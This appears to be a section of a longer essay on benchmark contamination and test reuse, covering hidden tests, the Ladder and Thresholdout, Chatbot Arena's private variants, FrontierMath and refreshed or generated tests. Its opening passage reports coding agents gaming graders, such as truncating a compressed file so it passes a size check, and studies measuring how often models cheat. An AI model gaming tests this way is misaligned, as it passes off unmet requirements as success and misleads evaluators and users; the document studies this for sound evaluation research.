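An agent can pass a test without meeting the task's requirements even if it has never seen anything like the test. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases among 4,487 successful runs on five coding benchmarks, including DeepSWE. For each run, an AI agent compared the solution with the task description and wrote new tests for anything that seemed missing. A new test counted only if the official solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the description required the behaviour it checked. By this standard, 34.4% of the successful runs violated a requirement, and the overall success rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%.

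Many of these were probably honest mistakes. In one task, an agent had to change several elements of a list at once, and its solution failed when the new values came from the same list, a case the existing tests had missed. The audit relies on language models to decide what a description implies, and it doesn't look for correct solutions that the original tests rejected. The 33.2% is therefore a stricter score, but not necessarily the true success rate.

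In other cases the agent exploits the grader, raising its mark without doing what the task asks. In one task from the audit, a compressed file had to be smaller than another, and the agent cut off the end of the file, which made it unreadable. Researchers can detect such behaviour by reading the agent's actions or by setting tests that contradict each other, so that no honest solution can pass. Reiter cites a study using contradictory tests in which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases. The newest models from some developers seem to cheat much less. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published the results of 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places. These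 results mainly compare companies, though Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute had found cheating on cybersecurity tasks by all five frontier models it tested. The two sets of tasks are too different to show how much cheating declined in between.

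## Hidden tests and the cost of reusing them

A hidden test is one whose items the evaluator keeps from the developers of the models being tested. The first premise of the argument against fixed tests is that developers know what is in them, and hiding the items is meant to make that premise false. If the items stay secret, a model can't recite the answers from its training data, an agent can't look them up, and a developer can't write many variations on each question. Developers can still prepare for similar tasks, and they learn a little about the hidden items from every score they receive.

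A single score reveals almost nothing about a hidden test, but developers can ask for many scores and publish the best one, or use each score to decide what to try next.

### The best of many scores

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 items, and a model's true accuracy on items of this kind is 50%. The standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 points. If a developer submits 100 equally good variants whose errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 2.5 standard errors, or about 4 points, too high, even though the developer hasn't seen any of the items.

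Variants of one model tend to fail on the same items, so the real effect is usually smaller. If the chance errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.75, picking the best of 100 variants adds about 2 points instead of 4.

There is also a limit on how wrong any of the scores is likely to be. For one submission and n items, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of an error larger than ε at no more than 2e^(−2ε²n). For k submissions, the chance that at least one score is that wrong is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

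ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, the limit is 4.3 points for one submission, 6.4 for 100 and 9.4 for a million. It grows slowly because the number of submissions, k, appears only inside a logarithm. A hidden test could therefore remain reliable through many submissions, provided developers finalize all of them before seeing any scores.

### Using one score to choose the next submission

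Developers look at a score, change something and try again, so the formula no longer applies. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) use a simple attack on a machine learning competition to show how badly the formula can fail. Contestants submit lists of yes-or-no answers and learn only the score of each list.

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, take the majority answer among the kept lists.
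4. Submit the result.

Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance, with an average of about 50.6% on a test with 4,000 items. The majority vote combines these small advantages, which inflates the final score by an amount on the order of √(k/n). The table compares this inflation with the limit for submissions fixed in advance. The attack figures are normal approximations for the same test size.

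| Random lists submitted | Limit if fixed in advance (95% confidence) | Expected gain from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.6 points | 11.1 points |
| 4,000 | 3.9 points | 21.4 points |

The final list does no better than chance on any other items. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The public score rose quickly with the number of submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about 50%.

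Nobody would do this to a language model test by accident, since it requires a model that gives random but repeatable answers. But a milder version can happen in ordinary research. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and a holdout set of another 10,000 kept aside for testing. Every example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could really do better than 50%. The analyst used the holdout set only to double-check each attribute, which sounds like good practice, and kept those that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. A classifier combining the 500 strongest of these attributes scored over 63% on the holdout set.

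### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst consult a holdout set many times. The organiser chooses a threshold, an amount of random noise and a budget. For each model the analyst submits, the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, give or take some noise, it reports the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
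3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout accuracy with noise added and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, a model that scores 71% on the training set and 70% on the holdout set will usually be given a score of 71%. One that scores 80% and 72% will be given something like 72.4%. The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics that hardly depend on any single record. If no single item has much influence on the reported scores, the analyst can't use those scores to fit particular items.

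In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout removed the false 63% accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them count against its budget.

The mathematical guarantee requires far more data than any language model benchmark has. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the formulas in the proof require about 70 million items. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments and say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use. Language models also have no training set that matches the test, but the proof allows any other estimate in place of the training score, so an evaluator could use scores on a public practice set.

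The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's algorithm, is simpler and made for leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by more than a set step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of one point, it would work like this:

| Submission | True score on the hidden items | Score the participant sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 70 |
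| 2 | 70.9 | 70 |
| 3 | 71.4 | 71 |
| 4 | 71.1 | 71 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 73 |

The participant can't tell that the second submission was better than the first or that the fourth was worse than the third. The reported score can also rise by a full point at most 100 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little. Knowing which submissions raised the reported score, and to what, is enough to reconstruct everything the participant has seen. There are therefore relatively few possible histories, and the earlier argument for fixed submissions works again if it covers all of them.

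For k submissions on a test of n items, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas the attack on an ordinary leaderboard achieves √(k/n). Ignoring constant factors, the bound is 23 percentage points for 100 submissions on 1,000 items, so the guarantee is of little use for a test that small. The practical results were better. Blum and Hardt also made a version that sets its own step by checking whether an improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. This version resisted their attack well, and on 1,785 real submissions to a competition about photo quality, it gave nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

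A participant can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running the algorithm once for each place on the leaderboard instead of once for each participant, which avoids the problem.

### Why reuse did less harm than expected

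By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets for about a decade, and many suspected that the scores had become meaningless. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this by building new versions of both sets, using new images from the original sources and the original labelling instructions. Every model scored lower on the new versions, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

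They split the drop into three possible parts. The adaptivity gap comes from fitting models to the old test, the distribution gap from the new images being different, and the rest is chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could explain only about one point. If adaptation explained the rest, later models should have lost the most, because researchers had chosen them after more rounds of tuning. Instead they lost less. The fitted line for ImageNet was

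new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so each extra point on the old test was worth 1.11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 it was worth 1.69. The models also stayed in almost the same order. Recht and colleagues could nearly recover the original ImageNet accuracies by keeping only the easiest new images, so they concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

The slopes are weaker evidence than the ranking, because a model close to 100% accuracy has few points to lose. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the error rate of the weakest model in the published summary nearly doubled. Some adaptation could have gone unnoticed, but not enough to change which models were best.

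Kaggle competitions offer a cleaner comparison because the site usually splits the test items into two parts at random, so neither part should be harder. Contestants see their scores on one part during a competition, and the other part decides the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Among the 34 that used plain accuracy, the overall trend differed noticeably between the two parts in only one, and its organisers confirmed that they hadn't split the data randomly. Among the top 10% of submissions, where the researchers expected the most overfitting, the difference was typically below one point.

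One competition, on insurance purchases, received 24,532 submissions, which were scored on a public part with 59,657 items. The public scores of the best entries were about one point too high. If the submissions had been fixed in advance, the formula above would limit this error to 1.1 points. Contestants did adapt their submissions to their scores, but the error was about the same as if they hadn't.

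This may be because, as Blum and Hardt had already suggested, people who use a test only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the last one are roughly following the Ladder without knowing it. Roelofs and colleagues questioned whether limiting the reuse of tests makes results more reliable. The exceptions they found were mostly competitions with very small tests or splits that weren't random. One had only 90 items in the public part of its test, and another used brain recordings from seven people.

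These studies are reassuring only about information that leaks through scores. They don't show that a public language model test is safe, because Kaggle contestants couldn't train their models on the test answers, while a language model may have been trained on a test's questions and answers from the web. The studies are more relevant to hidden tests, where developers may receive only scores.

Hidden tests still call for caution when they are small. Kaggle's large competitions had tens of thousands of test items, but some hidden tests for language models have fewer than 50. At 50% accuracy on 41 items, the standard error is 7.8 points, and the best of ten equally good, independent variants would score about 12 points above its true accuracy.

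### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a leaderboard that ranks models by people's preferences. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A model with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of their comparisons, not counting ties. Visitors keep writing new prompts, so there is no fixed set of items to memorise, but developers can still submit many models and choose among the results.

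*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many private variants on the main leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. The developers could see how each variant scored and choose to publish only one. In the paper's simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above the average.

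They also tried it on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of a small model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the leaderboard's operators had an interest in the outcome too.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test several variants and that the benefit was small. Its simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and this gain fades as new votes come in after release. LMArena also pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

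That last point doesn't contradict Singh and colleagues. Selection bias means picking the luckiest result within the margin of error. If 27 identical models each had a margin of about 20 points, like those two copies, the luckiest would score about 20 points too high. With more votes, both the margins and the gain would shrink. The operators are right that chance can't produce a lasting lead of 50 points on a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes.

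Most of the gain in the simulation by Singh and colleagues comes instead from differences in true quality among the simulated variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's operators, objects that finding the better variant is part of a benchmark's job, not an error. This is correct if a higher Arena score means a better model. But variants can also differ in how much they appeal to Arena's voters without being any more useful. Choosing the highest scorer then selects for test-specific gain as well as ability, and no number of new votes will remove that gain.

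The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly released version to the leaderboard. Willison was disappointed that their first response to the study ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all but the best. The public could have used the unpublished scores to judge how consistently a company produces good models.

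Developers who test private variants also collect prompts. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Raising the share of Arena data in their training mixture from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts from the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit for other tasks. The leaderboard's operators objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The experiment still shows that a developer can learn a lot about what a test rewards without seeing its future items.

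Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test several variants and receive the results privately, along with conversation data. If a model was tested before release, Arena treats its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct a score that was high by luck, but developers can still choose the variant that voters like best.

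### Prompts sent to the developer

An evaluator can test an open model on its own computers, but to test a closed model it normally has to send the developer every question through the developer's interface. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) mentions this exposure as a weakness of private testing. The evaluator keeps the answers, but the developer could have experts or a stronger model solve the questions. A contract can forbid the developer from storing the questions or training on them, but the evaluator is unlikely to notice a violation.

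The evaluator can expose the test more slowly by using only some of the items each time. If it draws 50 at random from a pool of 500 for each evaluation, a developer will on average have received 65% of the pool after ten evaluations, instead of all of it after one. But the standard error at 50% accuracy rises from 2.2 to 7.1 percentage points, which makes small improvements hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

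A hidden test also makes everyone else dependent on its owner. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) keep the language test in *M-GATE* private, publishing only a leaderboard and a few sample items. In one part, models have to find grammatical errors in 30 languages. The best model reached a correlation of only 0.36 with the correct answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linguists who wrote the sentences checked one another's work and then selected the hardest sentences. As with Humanity's Last Exam, selecting the hardest items can concentrate wrong answers in the key, and outsiders can't check how many of M-GATE's answers are wrong because the items are private.

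### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. The first version of the accompanying paper didn't mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. The funding became public on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with 2% for the best earlier model.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI has the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set. Epoch AI is free to test any model and publish the results. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI admitted that its contract had limited what it could disclose, and that it should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It also said there was a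 "verbal agreement" that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o3.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But OpenAI had access to most of the test while its competitors had none, which makes comparisons between their models harder to trust. A developer can also benefit without training on the problems, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model.

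The planned holdout set of 50 problems is too small to settle such doubts. Suppose a model with no unfair advantage would solve 25% of both the holdout set and the other 250 problems. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then 6.7 points. The score on the problems OpenAI had seen would have to be about 13 points higher for the gap to be statistically significant, so a smaller advantage could easily go unnoticed.

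The secrecy also made errors harder to find. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI released a major update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of these errors may not have affected scores, but mathematicians outside the project couldn't have found most of them because so few problems were public. The test now has 338 problems, including 43 especially hard ones, and only 12 are public. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it.

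Epoch AI's newer collection of unsolved problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, is public, and developers can pay for access to the programs that check proposed solutions. Epoch AI promises to sell this access to everyone on the same terms. Nobody knew the solutions when Epoch AI published the problems, so there was no answer key to leak. But solving a problem removes it from the test, and new ones take a lot of work to write.

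### Testing without exchanging files

One way to keep both the test and the model private is to bring them together under a third party's control. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe TRUCE, a 2024 system with two main options. Developers can give the model to the test's owner and trust them to run it correctly, or the two sides can use a secure computing environment that combines the model and the test. The system can also audit the test's quality, which would help with hidden errors like those in FrontierMath.

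Developers who give the evaluator their model's parameters no longer receive the questions. But companies are often unwilling to hand over the parameters of their best models, and the cost could exclude small open-source projects. Developers also still learn their scores, so the evaluator has to limit the number of attempts or use a method like the Ladder.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing the test in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. They rely on the way a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, reads a prompt. For every token in every layer, it calculates two lists of numbers called a key and a value. It stores them in a cache and uses them to write the answer, without going back to the original text. The proposal has four steps:

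1. The test's creators run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and save the cache, plus the model's internal numbers for the last token just before the final layer.
2. They publish these files with the answers in plain text, but not the questions.
3. An evaluator calculates a translation from the anchor model's internal numbers to those of the model being tested.
4. The tested model answers from the translated cache, and a grader compares the result with the published answer.

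A web crawler that copied these files by accident would do little harm, because ordinary pretraining uses text and the files don't contain the text of the questions.

Protection against a developer who wants the questions is much weaker. Researchers have already recovered text from such caches, although Al-Lawati and colleagues report that this works far less well on newer Transformer designs. A simpler attack might be to load the cache and ask the model to repeat the question, since a cache with enough information to answer a question may well have enough to restate it. A developer could also train the model to produce the published answer when given the cache as a fixed input. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest disguising the caches or withholding the anchor model's parameters, but withholding the parameters would again make the test depend on a trusted organisation.

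Translation between models could also distort scores. If it works better for models that resemble the anchor model, those models will have an advantage unrelated to ability. Al-Lawati and colleagues recommend running existing benchmarks in both forms to see whether the results agree. As with other hidden tests, though, readers can't inspect the questions for mistakes.

The files are also large. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes, compared with less than one megabyte for the text. Strong compression could reduce the cache to about 350 megabytes with a small loss of quality. The method works only for Transformers, and it suits single questions better than conversations or agent tasks. An agent's next input depends on what it has just done, so the test's creators can't calculate the whole cache in advance.

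## Refreshed tests, and whether a generator can be targeted

A refreshed test is one whose items the evaluator replaces, on a schedule or for each evaluation. The fourth premise of the argument against fixed tests is that a test stays in use long enough for developers to prepare for it, and evaluators replace the items to make that premise false. Unlike a hidden test, a refreshed test can be completely public, because knowing an old item doesn't help once it has been replaced. But the new items usually come from the same source or program as the old ones, so developers can still prepare for that kind of item.

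### Ways to refresh a test

| Method | Why a model can't have memorised the items | What developers can still prepare for |
|---|---|---|
| Use items published after the model's training data ends | They didn't exist yet | The kind of source they come from |
| Replace items on a schedule | The old items no longer count | The format and the subjects |
| Give a generator new seeds | There are too many possible items | The generator's rules |
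| Ask about future events | Nobody knows the answers yet | The typical questions and how often the answer is no |

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench (both 2024) made the first two methods popular. LiveBench's designers planned to release new questions every month, based on recent mathematics competitions, scientific papers and news articles. LiveCodeBench collects newly released programming problems. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) still cites both as examples of the approach, along with newer benchmarks that build questions from recently changed facts.

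Dated items also help detect memorisation. Suppose model A's training data ends in June, and it solves 70% of the problems published that spring but only 50% of those published in autumn. The autumn problems might be harder. Model B's data ends the previous December, so it has seen neither set, and it scores 60% on the spring problems and 55% on the autumn ones. The autumn problems therefore seem about five points harder, and the other 15 points of A's drop need another explanation, such as memorisation.

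An item is new only relative to a model. A problem from July is not new to a model whose training data ends in November, and a fair comparison of two models needs items that are newer than both. Dates can also be wrong. Tan and colleagues warn that developers' stated cutoffs may be incomplete and that a model may have seen an earlier copy of a text. Agents with internet access can look up the answers to new items as well as old ones.

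### Questions about the future

Questions about events that haven't happened avoid all of these problems, since there is no answer to memorise or look up. FreshBench, from 2025, tests how well models predict both future events and text published at different times.

A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the model gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose each event on a test has a 70% chance of happening. A model that always says 70% will have an average score of 0.21, and one that always says 60% will have 0.22. Individual results vary so much that an evaluator needs about 340 independent questions before this gap is twice its standard error. The evaluator also has to wait for the answers, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

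Developers can still learn what the questions are like. If 80% of a test's questions have the answer no, a model that knows nothing about the events can give each one a 20% chance and get an average score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. Knowing how often things happen is part of good forecasting, but this model has learned only how often the question writers ask about things that don't happen.

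### Compressing new text

Uncheatable Eval does without questions. Tan and colleagues collect newly published text and measure how well a model predicts it. A token to which the model gave a probability of p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Adding these up gives B, the number of bits for the whole document. The compression rate is

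CR = 100 × B / (8 × number of bytes in the document)

The better a model predicts text, the lower its compression rate. A 3,000-byte article normally takes up 24,000 bits. A model with a compression rate of 6% could store it in 1,440 bits, not counting the space the model itself takes up.

This method needs no answer key and works on base models, which often can't follow the instructions in an ordinary test. Tan and colleagues tested 80 models on 7,000 samples from July 2026, divided equally among 14 categories of fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. Gemma-4-31B had the best overall rate, 6.00%.

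The models' compression rates had a rank correlation of −0.88 with their accuracy on MMLU, so models that compressed technical text better also answered more questions correctly. But a formula based only on the number of parameters explains 91.5% of the variation in compression:

CR = 3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328

P is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 7.7% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 6.5% for one with 30 billion. Larger models also generally do better on MMLU, so the correlation is weak evidence that compression predicts which of two models of the same size is better.

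The choice of categories can also change the ranking. Gemma 3 12B had a slightly better overall rate than Qwen3.5-9B (6.57% to 6.59%), but without the non-English encyclopedia articles, Qwen would be ahead (6.46% to 6.55%). A developer who knows the categories can train on more text of those kinds. This would probably make the model better at predicting new papers or new code, which is a real improvement, but it might not make the finished assistant more useful.

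The next month's articles may also be easier or harder to compress than July's. Any test with new items has this problem, which makes old and new scores hard to compare.

### Comparing scores across versions

Suppose the best score on the spring version of a test was 60%, and a new model gets 55% on the autumn version. An older model that hasn't changed scored 50% in spring and 40% in autumn. If the autumn version is ten points harder for every model, the new model would have scored about 65% in spring and beaten the earlier best.

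Subtracting ten points from every model's score is one way to make the adjustment. Others are to reduce every score by the same percentage, or to reduce its log-odds, which are ln[p / (1 − p)] for a score of p, by the same amount. The table shows the result of each method for the new model and for a stronger one.

| What the harder version takes from every model | Spring equivalent of 55% | Spring equivalent of 85% |
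|---|---|---|
| Ten points | 65% | 95% |
| A fifth of its score | 69% | 106% |
| 0.41 of log-odds | 65% | 89% |

All three methods give the new model a score above 60%. Their scores differ more for strong models, and the second method gives an impossible result. Log-odds can't give a score above 100%, so they are the safest of the three.

Each method assumes that the older model's score fell because the items got harder, and that they got harder for other models to the same extent. The first assumption is false if the older model had memorised some of the spring items. The autumn version might then be no harder, and if the spring leader had memorised nothing, 55% really would be worse than 60%. The second is false if, for example, the autumn version has more geometry and the older model is unusually bad at it.

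The adjustment also adds noise. If each version has 300 items and the errors in the four scores are independent, the standard error of the comparison is 5.7 points, which is more than the new model's estimated lead of five. In practice the standard error would be somewhat smaller, because models that take the same version answer the same items, so their errors are partly shared.

An evaluator can avoid most of this by running the spring leader on the autumn version. If the developer has withdrawn that model, the evaluator can use several older models and check whether their scores all fell by a similar amount. Models that anyone can download are best for this, since nobody can change or withdraw them.

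### New seeds and old rules

A generator makes versions of a test much easier to compare. It draws every batch of items by the same rules, so a large new batch will have almost the same average difficulty as the last. For the same reason, a developer who trains a model on one batch also prepares it for the next.

PARAMETR-Bench, a framework from 2026, includes an experiment for detecting leaks. Its generators produce data-analysis tasks in physics, with images, tables and text files. An agent analyses the data with Python in an isolated environment, and another language model grades its report against criteria that the program fills in with the correct values for the task's seed.

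In May 2026 the framework's developer tested four models on two sets of four seeds each, using four tasks at the hardest setting. The first set, seeds 10 to 13, is public, and the second is private. The developer also published the data generated from the public seeds, hoping that later models would train on it. If a future model does much better on the public seeds than on the private ones, it has probably memorised something. The test can't give a result until there are models trained after the publication.

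The comparison can reveal memorised instances but not training on the generator. A model's score on each set consists of

public = A + R + M

private = A + R

where A is its ability, R is what it gains from knowing the generator's rules, and M is what it gains from remembering published instances. Subtracting one score from the other leaves M, and R disappears. The scores in this table are invented to show the effect.

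| What happened in training | Public seeds | Private seeds |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant training | 50% | 50% |
| The model memorised the published data | 70% | 50% |
| The model practised on a million instances with other seeds | 80% | 80% |
| The model became better at analysing data in general | 80% | 80% |

The last two models look exactly the same. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need tasks from outside the generator, such as real laboratory measurements.

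The experiment could also miss memorisation. Each set contains only 16 instances per model. If instance scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the two averages must differ by almost 18 points for the gap to be twice its standard error. The private seeds also have to be hard to guess. Anyone can run the public code, and a developer who generated training data from every seed up to 100,000 would include any private seed in that range.

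New seeds don't correct mistakes in a generator's rules either. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) checked two popular collections of generators, Reasoning Gym and SynLogic, with the help of language models, then confirmed the faults by hand. They found serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine SynLogic generators. One Reasoning Gym grader gave full marks for any answer that wasn't empty. One SynLogic generator could display conditions that contradicted its stored solution. A model trained on such a task can learn to exploit the fault, and its score will stay high however often the evaluator changes the seed.

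### What models learn from generators

Experiments can test whether training on a generator improves anything else. Reasoning Gym has been useful for this because it is designed for training as well as testing. It has over 100 generators for algebra, logic, games and other subjects. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models on some of the generators, then tested them on others.

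In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained on several tasks from one subject and tested on another task from the same subject. Its accuracy rose by 11.7 points in algebra and 6.3 in arithmetic, but only 2.0 in cognition. In games it rose from zero to 3.3%. These gains are smaller than one might expect for such similar tasks.

Training on one subject sometimes helped more with another. After the model practised algorithmic tasks, its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% in geometry. But training on algebra reduced its accuracy on abstract grid puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%. The large gains may come partly from better formatting, because the training also rewarded answers in the right format, and a model that gets almost nothing right in geometry may be giving answers in a form the grader rejects.

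The most useful results are on tests from outside Reasoning Gym. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on its mathematics tasks and tested them on GSM8K and MATH.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1 | 77.6 | 45.1 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.2 | 76.7 | 48.5 | 58.2 |

Only Qwen's gain of 9.7 points on MATH is clearly larger than chance. Llama gained 1.1 points on MATH, although its training was longer. The MATH prompt contained no worked examples, while the GSM8K prompt contained eight, so Qwen may have learned something in training about how to answer that examples would otherwise have shown it. The gain could also be real mathematical skill, but then it is odd that so little improvement appears in Llama or on GSM8K.

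Sileo and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in August 2026. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a mixture of web text and instructions, then repeated the training with 20% of the mixture replaced by generated problems. They compared four collections of these problems, including their own, Reasoning Core, and ran each version five times. The outside tests were DROP (reading with arithmetic), LogiQA (logic), ARC-Challenge (school science) and the algorithmic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

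| Generated problems | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 42.3 |

Two collections helped a lot with DROP, but most of the other differences are small. Reasoning Gym lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard by 2.9 points, even though those tasks resemble its puzzles more than DROP does. The comparison favours Reasoning Core in one respect, because Sileo and colleagues designed its short answers for this kind of training, while Reasoning Gym and SynLogic were mainly for reinforcement learning. Still, practice on generated puzzles helped with some tasks, did nothing for others and occasionally did harm, so it is hard to assume that it improves reasoning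 in general.

Both studies used small models, and large ones may learn more general lessons from the same problems.

### When learning the rules is enough

For some abilities, the rules are all there is to learn. For example, a model that can solve any new puzzle from a Sudoku generator can solve Sudoku.

Word problems are different. If a generator has 100 templates, a model can learn to recognise each one and apply its formula, such as xy − z for the pencils. It will then solve every new item from the generator, but it may fail on a problem with a 101st structure. This is true even if the seeds can produce billions of items. So training on a generator is harmless if its rules cover everything the score is supposed to show and the items have no regular features that make them easier than other problems of the same kind.

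An evaluator can test whether training has targeted a public generator by keeping some templates out of it. Suppose a developer's training raises a model's score by 40 points on the 100 public templates and by 10 points on 50 private templates that are equally difficult and had the same starting score. About a quarter of the gain carries over to new templates. If the private score also rises by 40 points, the model has learned something more general than the public templates.

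Designers can also vary the rules along with the items. In Reasoning Core, one generator creates both the rules of a game and its starting position, so a model can't prepare for one particular game, such as tic-tac-toe. The model can still adapt to how the generator words its rules and to the kinds of rules the generator can produce. To move further from a fixed generator, people have to write each task separately, with its own rule.

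### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, has used tasks of this kind since 2019. In the first version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, and official scores are based on a private set of tasks. François Chollet, who devised the series, wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, and the puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry.

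According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. The best competition score reached 53.5% in 2024, when teams began training their models further on each task's examples during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3 also made progress that year by reasoning at length before answering.

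ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complicated. People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the first version. The winning team in 2025 scored 24%, using a small model, large amounts of generated training data and further training during the test.

The foundation believes that developers' training has since defeated the design of both versions, intentionally or not. Neither version had a generator, but a developer can in effect build one by having a model invent and solve similar puzzles, checking the solutions automatically and training on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. Each private task still has a new rule, but if the private tasks are similar enough to the public ones, the model will have practised on something close to almost all of them.

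The foundation's published evidence for this is suggestive. ARC-AGI stores colours as numbers, and Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a task that didn't name any colours. The model had therefore almost certainly seen ARC-AGI data in training. But it could have learned the colours from the public tasks, which are widely available online, so this isn't evidence that Google generated millions more.

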